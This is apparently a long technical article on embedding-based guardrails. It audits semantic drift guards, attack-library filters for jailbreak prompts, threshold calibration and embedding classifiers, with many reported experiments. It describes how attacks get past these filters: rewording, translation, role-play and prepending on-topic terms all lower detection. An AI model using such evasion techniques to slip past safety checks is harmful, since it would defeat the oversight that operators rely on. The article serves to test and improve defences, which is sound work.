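A value above 0 means that wording contributes more to the score than meaning does, and a value of 1 means that wording accounts for all of the difference. The toy encoder ranks pairs perfectly by meaning when word overlap is held fixed, but most of its score still comes from wording.

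Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, explain how both can be true. They treat an embedding as a part $\mathbf{c}$ that represents the concept of interest joined to a part $\mathbf{z}$ that represents everything else, such as topic and style. The cosine mixes the two:

$$\cos(\mathbf{e}_1,\mathbf{e}_2)=\frac{\mathbf{c}_1\cdot\mathbf{c}_2+\mathbf{z}_1\cdot\mathbf{z}_2}{\|\mathbf{e}_1\|\,\|\mathbf{e}_2\|}$$

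Let $\mathbf{z}$ stand for wording, with a squared length of 9, and let $\mathbf{c}$ stand for meaning, with a squared length of 1. Two texts with identical wording and opposite meanings have a cosine of (−1 + 9)/10, or 0.8. Two texts with the same meaning and unrelated wording have a cosine of (1 + 0)/10, or 0.1. Real embeddings don't separate wording from meaning this neatly, but the example shows that a cosine can be higher for reversals than for paraphrases even when the embedding represents meaning correctly.

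Public benchmarks are not a substitute for matched pairs, because their sentence pairs share fewer words. In *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS*, Chiang, Chuang and colleagues (2023) measured word overlap on a scale from 0 to 100 and found averages of 56 and 61 in two standard similarity benchmarks. They built 6,000 pairs with an average of 93 by making small edits to Reddit comments, such as replacing a word with a synonym or an antonym, or negating the sentence. Across the 60 encoders they compared, training data mainly determined which pairs an encoder treated as similar. Encoders trained on a broad mix of sentence pairs mostly placed a sentence closer to its negation than to a version with one word replaced by a synonym. Those trained mainly on paraphrase and contradiction data were very sensitive to negation. Encoders whose benchmark averages differed by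 less than 0.2 points could behave very differently on these pairs.

### Frias's balanced test

Frias tested real encoders on pairs from all four cells of the table. The two tasks are deciding whether two hypotheses are the same and deciding whether a rewritten instruction keeps a constraint. Each task has ten anchors (original texts), each with one variant per cell, for a total of 80 pairs. Frias matched the overlap of same-meaning and opposite-meaning variants for each anchor, and ran no encoder while building the set. Nine configurations of seven encoders then scored the pairs, giving 18 combinations of configuration and task.

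| Comparison | AUROC over the 18 combinations |
|---|---|
| Distant agreements against close opposites | 0 to 0.040 |
| Same against opposite meaning, within each level of overlap | 0.440 to 0.815 |
| Close against distant wording, within each meaning | 0.975 to 1.000 |

The top row reproduces the natural test set, and its AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 combinations. With ten pairs on each side, that means all 100 comparisons came out the wrong way. Only two of the 184,756 ways to divide 20 scores into two groups of ten separate the groups perfectly, so chance would produce such a result about once in 92,000 tries. That calculation treats the pairs as independent, but they share anchors. Allowing for this raises the probability to 2 in 1,024, which is still small.

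Once Frias held overlap constant, the same encoders ranged from useless to fairly good on the same texts. The control in the bottom row confirms that the encoders and the test were working. Its scores are near-perfect partly because Frias made the close and distant wordings differ so much in overlap. With a much smaller gap, the AUROC for wording fell to between 0.62 and 0.93.

The hardest contrast compared reversals with paraphrases when both had an index of about 0.72 with the anchor. The two best encoders, bge and mxbai, scored 0.90 and 0.895 on hypotheses and 0.79 and 0.82 on constraints. The production drift guard uses a version of the encoder nomic-embed-text that keeps only 256 numbers from each embedding. That version scored near chance in the balanced test, with 0.535 on hypotheses and 0.44 on constraints. The full embedding scored 0.49 and 0.55, so shortening it was not the only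 cause of the poor results.

The samples are small, so the 95% interval for bge's 0.90 runs from 0.73 to 1.00, and only eight of the 18 combinations were clearly above chance on that contrast. One language model wrote the pairs, mostly as short software and clinical instructions, and a single annotator labelled them. The evidence for the inversion is strong because it appeared in every combination, but the ranking of individual encoders is much less certain.

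A larger test in *Computation Over Geometry* (Deng, 2026) suggests that the high scores are less general than they looked. It used 900 English pairs with matched word overlap from PAWS-X, a dataset in which many pairs contain the same words in a different order. Most encoders designed for search had an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.65, and the best of 19 reached 0.70. The test included MiniLM and three BGE models, so weaker encoders alone don't explain the gap from Frias's results.

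The kind of difference between the texts probably explains much of it. BGE-small scored 0.59 on the PAWS-X pairs but 0.82 on pairs of Quora questions, again with matched overlap. Deng suggests that non-duplicate questions tend to differ in topic, which separate embeddings represent well, while rearranged sentences keep the topic and change only who did what. An audit therefore needs pairs that differ in the ways the check has to catch.

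Frias made this mistake despite knowing about the problem. At one stage, the study's main claim was that a reversal moves an embedding less than a restatement does. This held in all 180 comparisons, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3. But the reversals shared most of their words with the anchor, while the restatements shared almost none. With word overlap held constant, reversals moved the embedding more than restatements did in 29 of 36 comparisons. Frias withdrew the claim after a review by language-model agents.

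### One cutoff for two levels of overlap

An encoder can do well in the balanced test and still be unusable with a single cutoff. In the toy example, a cutoff of 0.96 separates agreement from reversal in the close pairs, and a cutoff of 0.68 does so in the distant pairs. Applying 0.96 to every pair rejects the distant agreement, while applying 0.68 accepts the close reversal.

Balanced accuracy measures this effect. It averages the share of same-meaning pairs that the check accepts and the share of opposite-meaning pairs that it rejects, so chance is 0.5. Either cutoff gets 0.75 on the toy example, and no single cutoff does better. At a cutoff of 0.80, the default in two of the products above, the check accepts both close pairs and rejects both distant ones. Its balanced accuracy is then 0.5, even though the AUROC within each level of overlap is still 1.

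Frias found the same pattern in real encoders. The best cutoff for close wording differed from the best for distant wording by 0.11 to 0.56, with a median of 0.26. Frias then tried five cutoffs from software or vendors' advice (0.30, 0.40, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.95) on every configuration and both tasks. Across the 90 combinations, the median balanced accuracy was 0.525 and the highest was 0.70. On the same texts, the answer grader accepted between 42.5% and 85% of wrong answers, depending on the encoder. In 20% to 90% of cases, the redundancy filter dropped the document that disagreed.

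None of the four component test suites Frias read had a case in which two texts shared wording but differed in meaning, so every test could pass without developers seeing the fault.

Tuning the cutoff may not help if reversals are common in the inputs. Deng built a question-answering system with 2,222 stored sentences and set its cutoff on a separate sample of queries. For some queries, the right entry was missing but a near-copy with a changed meaning was present. The system should have declined to answer these queries, but it answered 99% of them, always with the near-copy.

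Studies of answer caches show the downside of a stricter cutoff on more ordinary text. These caches reuse answers rather than screen for harmful content, but the decision is the same. In *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, Xin and Abouelseoud (2026) replayed about 210,000 requests, of which 60,000 were chat prompts and the rest were web searches. A hit is a request that the cache answers with a stored reply.

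| Cutoff | Chat: hits | Chat: hits that were wrong | Search: hits | Search: hits that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 99.7% | 11% | 85.6% | 40% |
| 0.97 | 72.8% | 7% | 28.1% | 17% |
| 0.99 | 36.1% | 7% | 10.9% | 13% |

Raising the cutoff from 0.97 to 0.99 halved the hits on chat prompts without reducing the share that were wrong. Some of those errors may not be real, because a blinded human check found the correctness labels unreliable at high similarity. *TweakLLM* (2025) found that about 90% of matches on Quora questions were correct at a cutoff of 0.70. At 0.97, with a second model reordering the candidates, 97% were correct, but the cache found only about a fifth of the matches it should have.

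Frias also tried methods without a fixed cutoff. One was a tool that divides text wherever similarity drops by an unusual amount, and it missed all 20 changes of meaning with all nine configurations. Another method, which Frias found in an existing pipeline, moved the embeddings into hyperbolic space, a curved geometry that can suit hierarchies when an encoder learns in it from the start. Applied afterwards to embeddings $u$ and $v$ of length 1, with curvature setting $k$, it gives the distance

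$$d_k(u,v)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\,\operatorname{arcosh}\!\left(1+\tfrac{1}{2}\sinh^2(2\sqrt{k})\,\|u-v\|^2\right)$$

For any fixed $k$, this distance increases with the ordinary distance, which for vectors of length 1 increases as the cosine falls. The ranking of pairs therefore stays the same.

### A guard that approved every edit

The drift guard was meant to preserve an instruction's meaning as an agent system rewrote it. Frias tested it on 56 edits that broke the meaning and 15 faithful rewrites. Of these, 26 edits and 5 rewrites came from an existing corpus. A language model wrote the others in a separate session that included neither the earlier texts nor the code.

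The guard caught none of the 56 edits that changed the meaning. One edit turned "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" into an instruction to administer the drug. That pair scored 0.9608, far above the cutoff of 0.60. The guard also approved all 15 faithful rewrites, so it rejected nothing in this test.

The guard failed partly because its cutoff was far below every edit's score. The lowest score among the 56 edits was 0.832, so the common default of 0.80 would also have approved them all. A better cutoff would not have fixed the guard, because the faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993, in the middle of the range for the harmful edits. Even when Frias chose the cutoff using the test data, balanced accuracy reached only 0.573 on the existing corpus and 0.55 on the separate one.

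Frias also calculated the AUROC for each kind of edit, as the chance that a faithful rewrite scored above an edit of that kind.

| Edit | Existing corpus | Separate corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker obligation, such as "must" to "should" | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Changed quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Deleted constraint | 0.480 | 0.467 |

The guard did worse on weakened obligations and changed quantities than on negation, the edit with the worst reputation. These edits leave nearly all of the sentence in place, and a changed dose or a safety step made optional can do as much damage as a reversal. Each figure depends on only five or ten faithful rewrites, so the order of the rows is suggestive at best.

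Because the corpora also had the natural imbalance in wording, the low values measure how the guard behaves on the kinds of edits people and models write, not how well the encoder represents meaning. The guard's behavior matters more to its operator. However, this was a single guard with a weak encoder, and one built on bge might have ranked some of these edits better.

### Three repairs that failed on new text

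Frias tested two repairs. The obvious one was to replace the guard's encoder with mxbai, one of the two best at separating reversals from paraphrases, and keep a single cutoff. The other corrected for wording directly, using a logistic regression on the cosine and the Jaccard index. Frias fitted both repairs on the balanced pairs, froze every setting, and then applied them to the guard's two corpora. An earlier experiment had tried a natural language inference (NLI) model, a kind of cross-encoder that judges whether one text implies or contradicts another.

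| Repair | Existing corpus | Separate corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Better encoder | 0.485 | 0.433 |
| Cosine and Jaccard index together | 0.750 | 0.533 |
| NLI model (AUROC) | 0.831 | 0.533 |

Chance performance is 0.5 in every row. The better encoder failed on both corpora, as Frias had predicted. It can tell a reversal from a paraphrase when both share the same number of words with the original, but natural reversals share far more words than natural paraphrases do. A good result in the balanced test therefore justifies continuing with an encoder but not deploying it.

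Frias expected the combined model to work, and it did on the existing corpus. Faithful rewrites in that corpus had Jaccard indices between 0.11 and 0.50, while harmful edits averaged about 0.65, so high overlap was a useful warning sign. In the separate corpus, faithful rewrites ranged from 0.06 to 0.79. The relationship between wording and meaning had changed with the author, so the correction no longer applied. A team that tested only on its own examples would have seen a score of 0.75 and deployed the model.

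The NLI result doesn't rule out a modest benefit, because its 95% interval on the separate corpus runs from 0.36 to 0.71. Other tests suggest that reading the two texts together can work, depending on the model's training. On Deng's PAWS-X pairs, the cross-encoder BGE-reranker-large reached an AUROC of 0.94. Other cross-encoders, trained to judge whether a passage is relevant to a search, scored between 0.55 and 0.64.

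Xin and Abouelseoud tested one of these relevance models as a second check on borderline cache matches. On web searches, it did worse than raising the cutoff. Training it further on borderline cases from each dataset raised its AUROC from 0.60 to 0.71 on searches and from 0.72 to 0.88 on chat prompts. When they chose its decision threshold on earlier requests and tested it on later ones, it beat the fixed cutoff in all 18 settings, six each for searches, chat prompts and Quora questions. But on customer-support messages spanning several years, the share of reusable answers drifted and the extra training made results worse.

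### Running the audit

The test starts with anchors from the check's own traffic, such as real instructions for a drift guard or real prompts for a filter. The anchors should be about as long as the texts the check will process, because a one-word change moves the embedding of a longer text less. When Keuren and colleagues inserted either "not" or an article into web sentences, the best Dutch encoder's scores for the two insertions overlapped by 9% for short sentences and by 29% for sentences of all lengths.

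Next, write four variants of each anchor. For "Block the account after three failed logins", they could be:

| | Close wording | Distant wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Same meaning** | "Lock the account after three failed logins" (0.75) | "If someone enters a wrong password three times, suspend their access" (0.06) |
| **Opposite meaning** | "Unlock the account after three failed logins" (0.75) | "If someone enters a wrong password three times, restore their access" (0.06) |

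The figures in brackets are Jaccard indices with the anchor. Writing the distant opposite as a small edit of the distant agreement keeps their overlap with the anchor equal. If the check has to catch weakened obligations and changed quantities as well as reversals, the opposite-meaning variants should include all three. Close agreements take the most care because each synonym has to fit the sentence and preserve its meaning. Chiang and colleagues spent 72 hours choosing synonyms and antonyms for 1,000 sentences. A language model can draft the variants faster, but at least two people should confirm the labels without seeing any similarity scores.

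The next step is to check the balance before running an encoder. Within the close column, the average Jaccard index should be nearly the same for agreements and opposites, and likewise within the distant column. Frias's first set, written by hand, failed this check, with averages of 0.72 and 0.52 in cells that should have matched. Deng's English pairs had a gap of only 0.002. Frias used a permutation test, which shuffles the labels many times to see how often chance alone produces a gap that large. With ten pairs per cell, such a test can miss a real imbalance, so the size of the gap should be considered too.

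Score the pairs within each level of overlap. With $n$ pairs per cell, the AUROC at level $k$ is

$$A_k=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\left[s^{\text{same}}_{k,i}>s^{\text{opposite}}_{k,j}\right]$$

where $s$ is a cosine and a tie counts as half. Report the close and distant results separately as well as their average, and break them down by kind of edit. If an encoder is guessing and the pairs are independent, the standard error of $A_k$ is $\sqrt{(2n+1)/(12n^2)}$. Ten pairs per cell give a 95% margin of about 0.26 either way, while 100 give about 0.08, so a builder who wants to choose between two similar encoders needs far more pairs than Frias had.

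The test should also compare close pairs against distant ones. If the encoder can't separate them, something in the setup is probably broken. The next step is to apply the actual cutoff and record, for each cell, the share of agreements it accepts and the share of opposites it rejects. A check that accepts every close pair and rejects every distant one is measuring wording, whatever its AUROC.

The last step is to repeat the audit on pairs written by someone who has not seen the first set, with every setting fixed in advance. The new pairs should include some edits and rewrites that this person wrote naturally, without matching the overlap, because the deployed check will have to handle such text. Frias's separate corpus came from an isolated language model session, and another person's writing could differ from the first set more than that corpus did.

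## Matching prompts against a library of known attacks

A library filter compares each incoming prompt with thousands of known attacks and blocks it if it closely matches any of them. The method works well when attackers reuse a familiar template. In tests by Alanova and colleagues, it caught 92% of templated attacks while blocking 1% of harmless prompts. On the most varied set of harmful prompts, it caught 3% at the same false positive rate. Differences in wording may explain some of that gap, but many of the missed prompts may ask for things that nothing in the library covers.

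### Building the filter

The filter scores a prompt by its highest cosine similarity to any stored attack, so adding an attack to the library can raise a prompt's score but never lower it. At a fixed threshold, a larger library therefore catches at least as many attacks and blocks at least as many harmless prompts. If each of $N$ stored prompts matches a share $p$ of harmless traffic, the false positive rate can be as high as $Np$. With 13,811 stored prompts, keeping that worst case under 1% would require each one to match fewer than one harmless prompt in 1.4 million. Real matches overlap, so the actual rate is lower than $Np$, but a single vague entry that matches 1% of harmless traffic is enough to bring the rate to 1%.

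Alanova and colleagues built their library from 15,237 prompts labeled unsafe in a public dataset. They removed duplicates, very short prompts and malformed text, then kept a prompt only if at least one of two safety classifiers also classified it as unsafe.

A library can also be very small. API7's *Semantic Screening Guardrails* describes gateway software that passes requests from applications to language models. Its operators write a few examples of what to block. They can also list examples of what to allow, and the gateway then refuses anything that resembles none of them. It embeds each user message separately, because a short attack would barely change the embedding of a long, ordinary conversation. By default it checks at most eight messages per request, starting with the newest, so operators must raise the limit to screen every message in longer conversations.

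### Results on four test sets

Alanova and colleagues tested their English library on four public datasets with three multilingual encoders. The table shows the share of harmful English prompts that the filter caught at a 1% false positive rate.

| Test set | BGE-M3 | multilingual-e5-large | jina-embeddings-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the library | 25.6% | 24.4% | 12.4% |
| Templated attacks | 91.9% | 95.2% | 93.8% |
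| JailbreakBench | 23.0% | 15.0% | 19.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 3.3% | 3.9% | 3.8% |

JailbreakBench contains 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. Aegis 2.0 is a large Nvidia dataset covering many kinds of unsafe content, often without any jailbreak template. The three encoders differ by a few points on most sets, but none does well outside the templated attacks.

The result in the first row is surprising, because the library came from the training portion of the same dataset. A shared source should make the harmful prompts easy to recognise, but it probably also makes the harmless ones resemble the library. Labelling errors may contribute too, since the researchers cleaned the library more thoroughly than the test prompts. In any case, this test set cannot show how the filter handles attacks from a new source.

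The templated attacks are good evidence that embeddings capture more than shared words. The researchers translated the prompts into Russian, Chinese and Arabic, so they had few words in common with an English library. The filter using BGE-M3 still caught 78.5% to 87.7% of the translated prompts at the 1% limit.

They also tested smaller versions of the library. These are the English results with BGE-M3 for a quarter of the library and for all of it.

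| Test set | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Same source as the library | 94.8% → 98.1% | 63.2% → 80.1% |
| Templated attacks | 82.4% → 94.0% | 0.7% → 1.8% |
| JailbreakBench | 62% → 80% | 28% → 55% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 16.9% → 28.8% | 5.5% → 11.8% |

A larger library was clearly worthwhile on the templated attacks, where it raised the catch rate by 12 points and the false alarm rate by about one point. On JailbreakBench, it raised the catch rate by 18 points and the false alarm rate by 27 points.

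The false alarm rates are far above 1% because the filter used a lower threshold than in the first table. The paper does not give the threshold for these results, but they are consistent with 0.66, which Alanova and colleagues chose to approximate a 1% false positive rate across languages. At that threshold, with the same encoder and the full library, the filter blocked between 1.8% and 80% of harmless English prompts, depending on the dataset.

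### The reported 96% fall in successful attacks

Alanova and colleagues also placed the filter in front of three language models and counted successful jailbreaks. On the dataset that supplied the library, successes fell by an average of 96.2%. Alanova and colleagues do not state the threshold they used, but it cannot have been the one that gives a 1% false positive rate.

The filter catches too few prompts at the 1% limit to explain the drop in successful attacks on the model Qwen3-4B. Of 500 harmful prompts in machine-translated Russian, 214 succeeded without the filter and 5 succeeded with it. At the 1% limit, the filter catches 111 of the 500 (22.2%). Even if all 111 would otherwise have succeeded, 103 successful attacks would remain.

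The 5 remaining successes were 62.5% of the prompts that passed the filter, so only 8 passed. The same calculation for the other translations gives between 4 and 14 prompts, so the filter blocked 97% to 99% of harmful prompts. The highest catch rate the paper lists for translated prompts from this dataset is 90.8%, at a threshold that also blocked 55% of harmless prompts. The 96% figure therefore probably comes from a filter that would be unusable on ordinary traffic.

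The other reductions came at very different false positive rates. On JailbreakBench, successful attacks fell by 43.7%, but the counts for all six sets of translated prompts match a filter that blocked 32% to 46% of harmless prompts. Successful templated attacks fell by 50.0%. This reduction is smaller than the headline figure but more useful, because most of the counts for translated prompts fit a threshold that blocked less than 1% of harmless prompts.

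### False alarms in ordinary traffic

Suppose a service receives 100,000 prompts, of which 500 are harmful. At a false positive rate of 1%, the filter wrongly flags 995 of the 99,500 harmless prompts. How many of the 500 harmful prompts it catches depends on which test set they resemble.

| Harmful prompts resemble | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
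| Templated attacks | 460 | 995 | 32% |
| JailbreakBench | 115 | 995 | 10% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 17 | 995 | 1.6% |

If $h$ is the harmful share of traffic, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{h\cdot\text{TPR}}{h\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-h)\cdot\text{FPR}}$$

For half the flags to be correct, false alarms cannot outnumber catches. Even with the templated attacks, the filter could block no more than one harmless prompt in 216, and with prompts like those in JailbreakBench, no more than one in 865. These figures assume the catch rate stays the same, but a threshold strict enough to meet either limit would lower the catch rate further.

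*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) makes the same argument about detectors of prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a model's instructions. A library filter is easier to justify when a match only sends the prompt to a slower check or supplies examples to a language model that makes the decision.

### How much of the failure comes from wording

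The drop from 92% to 3% cannot be attributed to wording alone, because Aegis contains kinds of harm that the library may not cover, and a filter can miss those even if its encoder ignores wording. Testing for a lexical confound requires harmful prompts that share the aims of attacks in the library but use different words.

API7's *Calibrate Semantic Screening Guardrails* reports a test that comes closer to this. On 1 September 2026, the company ran 250 English and Chinese prompts through five encoders. The attacks covered five policies, including weapons, drugs and jailbreaks, and each policy had a library of four examples per language. For each encoder, API7 chose the lowest threshold that blocked at most 5% of harmless prompts. At those thresholds, all five encoders caught every close paraphrase in English, but the other English results were much more mixed.

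| Encoder | Threshold | Same intent, rewritten | Role-play | Indirect approach | Same goal, unrelated words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-embedding-001 | 0.67 | 93% | 87% | 93% | 73% |
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.43 | 67% | 40% | 67% | 40% |
| qwen3-embedding-8b | 0.63 | 73% | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.47 | 53% | 27% | 33% | 20% |
| bge-m3 | 0.61 | 67% | 40% | 27% | 13% |

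Each percentage is based on only 15 attacks, so 13% means two were caught. API7 also did not measure word overlap, and an attack phrased in unrelated words may differ in what it literally asks for. Still, the gap between close paraphrases and unrelated wording is large for four of the five encoders. API7 sells the product, so it had little incentive to make these results look bad.

*Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* states that library matching misses few variations of known jailbreaks. In API7's test, this held for close paraphrases but much less for loose rewordings.

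A builder can check an existing test set with the overlap measure from *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*. Here, the measure is each harmful prompt's highest Jaccard index with any stored prompt, after removing common words such as "the". If the filter catches mostly prompts with high overlap, the test provides little evidence about how it handles attacks in new words. A low catch rate among low-overlap prompts could still be due to new subjects rather than new wording, so someone also has to check whether the library covers what those prompts ask for.

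### Harmless prompts that resemble attacks

The opposite error occurs when a harmless prompt lands too close to a stored attack. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Safe-Embed*, studied this with 11 encoders, many of which are now old. They used 250 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts with similar wording, divided into ten types. Because some encoders give high scores to almost any pair, they adjusted each cosine by the encoder's average for random pairs, $m$:

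$$\cos_{\text{norm}}=\frac{\cos-m}{1-m}$$

An adjusted score of 0 means a pair is no more similar than two random prompts, and 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. The average was 0.36 for figurative language and 0.42 for homonyms, words like "kill" that have a harmless sense and a harmful one. It was 0.59 when only the context made a prompt safe, as when someone asks how to steal a car in a video game. Questions about history had the highest average, at 0.64. One of these pairs consists of a question about why Hitler attacked Poland and another about why he was right to.

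Word overlap alone probably does not explain this order. The car pair and the Hitler pair both have a Jaccard index of 0.73. A third pair, about gutting a fish and gutting a human, has an index of 0.78, yet pairs of its apparent type, where only the target changes, averaged 0.49. But Kim and colleagues did not match overlap between types. They also did not compare these scores with those of harmful paraphrases, so their results show which lookalikes are hardest but not how many a filter would block.

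A second experiment gives a better idea of the risk. The researchers asked GPT-4 to turn each of 939 unsafe prompts into five safe ones by changing only a small part, then recorded the score of the safe version closest to the original. For text-embedding-3-large, the adjusted score averaged 0.636, which corresponds to an ordinary cosine of about 0.68. API7's threshold for that encoder was 0.43. If the unsafe original were in the library, a filter with that threshold would usually block its closest safe version.

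The encoders also differed in how well they grouped harmful prompts. For each prompt, Kim and colleagues counted how many of its ten nearest neighbours belonged to the same category of harm. Requests for personal data grouped well, while disinformation and hate speech did not. A library probably needs more examples for the broader categories, but each added example increases the risk of false alarms.

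### Adding words to an unchanged question

Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi (2026) isolated the effect of wording more directly in *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, though their filter checks for topic rather than harm. It protects a chatbot about Japanese export controls by refusing questions on other subjects. One version averages the embeddings of 86 on-topic questions into a single vector, the centroid, and refuses any prompt whose cosine similarity to it is too low. The other is a support vector machine, a classifier trained on the same 86 questions and 86 unrelated ones.

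The researchers then added one to five random export-control terms to the front of off-topic prompts. The request stayed the same, so any change in the refusal rate came from the added words. The table shows the share of 336 off-topic prompts refused with one added term and with five.

| Encoder | Centroid | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| bge-multilingual-gemma2 | 98.5% → 100% | 98.2% → 51.5% |
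| bge-m3 | 71.4% → 28.6% | 97.0% → 70.2% |
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 55.1% → 8.9% | 98.2% → 68.5% |
| Japanese BERT | 71.4% → 58.3% | 96.4% → 64.3% |
| Japanese-English Sentence-BERT | 78.0% → 19.6% | 89.3% → 56.5% |

In nine of the ten combinations, a few relevant words let many more irrelevant questions through. The study does not report how often the filters refused these 336 prompts without added terms, so the full effect may be larger.

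On these 336 prompts, the centroid resisted this trick better than the classifier only with bge-multilingual-gemma2. With the other four encoders, the classifier refused more prompts however many terms were added. Rzepka and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the centroid is more resistant. The near-perfect centroid result is also hard to interpret, because a filter that refused everything would score 100% and the study reports no refusal rate for new on-topic questions.

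The same trick could work in reverse against an attack library, with harmless words moving an attack's embedding away from its stored copy, but the study did not test this. Some other evidence favours trained classifiers. When Ahmed and colleagues compared seven ways of classifying the same embeddings, the one that used a prompt's five nearest neighbours caught the fewest harmful prompts, at 86.0%. Its flags were also the most often correct, at 96.3%, so part of the difference comes from its flagging prompts less readily.

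### Why a threshold does not carry over to another encoder

In API7's test, a threshold of 0.55 blocked none of the 40 harmless English prompts with text-embedding-3-large but 55% of them with gemini-embedding-001, because the Gemini model gives higher scores. Its highest score for a harmless prompt on an unrelated topic was 0.542, above text-embedding-3-large's median score for attacks, 0.487.

The difference comes partly from training. According to the model card *bge base en*, the encoder's scores mostly fall between 0.6 and 1 because its developers used a temperature of 0.01 in the contrastive loss. At that temperature, a matching text whose cosine similarity is just 0.1 higher than an unrelated text's gets about 22,000 times the weight. Training then does little to push unrelated texts further away, so a score above 0.5 is almost no evidence that two texts are similar.

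The E5 encoders behave similarly. In the discussion thread *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences*, their developer suggests rescaling scores from the range 0.7 to 1 to the range −1 to 1. This makes the numbers easier to read but leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so the operator still has to choose a threshold.

Alanova and colleagues' results show that a threshold chosen for one encoder can fail badly with another. On the templated attacks, a 1% false positive rate required a threshold of 0.68 with BGE-M3 and 0.87 with multilingual-e5-large. On Aegis, the E5 encoder blocked 98% of harmless prompts at a threshold of 0.80, so at BGE-M3's threshold of 0.68 it would have blocked nearly everything.

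API7's gateway has no default similarity threshold and rejects a block list that doesn't set one. WSO2's *Semantic Prompt Guard* supports encoders from several providers but has a single default of 0.65, which WSO2 advises operators to adjust. In API7's test, the median attack scored 0.45 and 0.49 with OpenAI's two encoders, so a threshold of 0.65 would have missed at least half the attacks with either one.

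### Calibrating the threshold on real traffic

An operator can set the false positive rate directly by scoring a sample $H$ of harmless prompts against the library. For a target rate $\alpha$, the threshold is

$$t_\alpha = Q_{1-\alpha}\big(\{s(x): x\in H\}\big)$$

where $s(x)$ is a prompt's highest cosine with the library and $Q_{1-\alpha}$ is the value that a share $1-\alpha$ of the scores do not exceed. With 10,000 harmless prompts and a target of 1%, the operator sorts the scores and places the threshold just below the 100th highest.

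The sample used to set the threshold has to come from the service's own users. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues tested this in *Beyond AUROC* (2026) with detectors that read a language model's internal activations. One of them, MTK, compares each prompt with 800 harmless and 800 malicious examples, so it somewhat resembles a library filter. The researchers set its threshold to block 5% of prompts from a curated set of instructions. It then blocked 12% to 27% of real users' prompts, depending on the language model.

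The sample also has to be large. If the true rate is 1%, a test on $n$ prompts has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.01\times0.99/n}$, which is about one percentage point for 100 prompts and a tenth of a point for 10,000. JailbreakBench has only 100 harmless prompts, so a 1% false positive rate there means one false alarm. The true rate for similar prompts could be above 5%, in which case the earlier example would have more than 5,000 false alarms instead of 995.

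Real traffic also contains attacks. If 0.5% of the sample is harmful and nobody removes those prompts, attacks could account for up to half of the top 1% of scores. The threshold would then be higher than intended and let more attacks through. Someone should read the highest-scoring prompts and remove the harmful ones before setting the threshold.

API7 recommends calibrating in two stages. The operator first scores harmful and harmless sample texts to find a candidate threshold, then runs the filter on live traffic in a monitoring mode that records scores without blocking anything. Recording the scores of allowed prompts is important too, because a filter whose threshold is slightly above every score produces no alerts, just like a filter that is not running.

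Sample texts should cover every language that users write in. With text-embedding-3-large and an English library, the median attack scored 0.487 in English but 0.378 in Chinese, below API7's threshold of 0.43. A Chinese library raised the Chinese median to 0.463. With bge-m3, Chinese attacks scored about as high as English ones even against the English library.

Once the threshold is fixed, the operator can measure the catch rate on harmful prompts that are not in the library. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting this rate separately for each family of attacks, because an average can hide a family that the detector misses almost entirely. They also found that changing the reference examples to catch more of one family could reduce detection of others. A library filter can have the same problem, because new entries raise the scores of some harmless prompts. The operator may then need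 a higher threshold to stay within the false alarm limit, and the filter will miss attacks that only just reached the old one.

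## Training a classifier on embeddings and testing what it has learned

A trained classifier learns a rule from labelled examples instead of comparing each prompt with stored attacks, and it applies that rule to prompts that may resemble none of the examples. Classifiers often exceed 98% accuracy when the test prompts come from the same datasets as the training prompts. This is weak evidence of what they have learned, because counting words can do nearly as well. In one experiment, classifiers with near-perfect scores still flagged most of the harmful prompts after a language model had rewritten them to be harmless. Classifiers also perform worse on datasets that supplied none of their training examples.

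### How the classifier learns

To train a logistic regression, software searches for the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \log\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)}\right)+\frac{\|w\|^2}{2C}$$

where $x_i$ is the embedding of the $i$-th training prompt, and $y_i$ is 1 if the prompt is harmful and −1 if it is harmless. The sum grows when the classifier confidently picks the wrong label. The last term penalises large weights, and a larger $C$ makes that penalty milder. A new prompt with $w\cdot x+b$ above zero is more likely harmful than not, according to the classifier.

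A probe learns in the same way, but its input comes from inside a language model. The builder runs each prompt through the model and records the vector it computes at one layer, usually for the last token, because that vector can carry information from all the earlier tokens. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, averaged the vectors of the last eight tokens instead. If the model is going to answer the prompt anyway, it computes these vectors regardless, so the probe adds almost no computation.

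Nothing in the formula mentions harm. The classifier uses whatever separates the two sets of examples, and a toy case shows what can go wrong. Suppose an embedding has two numbers. The first is 1 if the prompt asks for something dangerous and 0 otherwise. The second is 2 if the prompt begins with "How to" and 0 otherwise. Every harmful training prompt is (1, 2) and every harmless one is (0, 0). With equal numbers of each, training puts twice as much weight on the second number as on the first and places the boundary halfway between the two groups. Up to a constant factor, the score is

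$$x_1+2x_2-2.5$$

The harmful prompts score 2.5 and the harmless ones −2.5, so training accuracy is perfect. But a harmless "How to" question, at (0, 2), scores 1.5 and gets flagged, while a dangerous request worded differently, at (1, 0), scores −1.5 and passes. The first number in the embedding would have been enough to classify all four kinds of prompt correctly, but the second also separated harmful from harmless prompts in the training data. Including enough harmless "How to" questions in that data would have made the classifier rely on the first number instead.

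### Comparison with a word count

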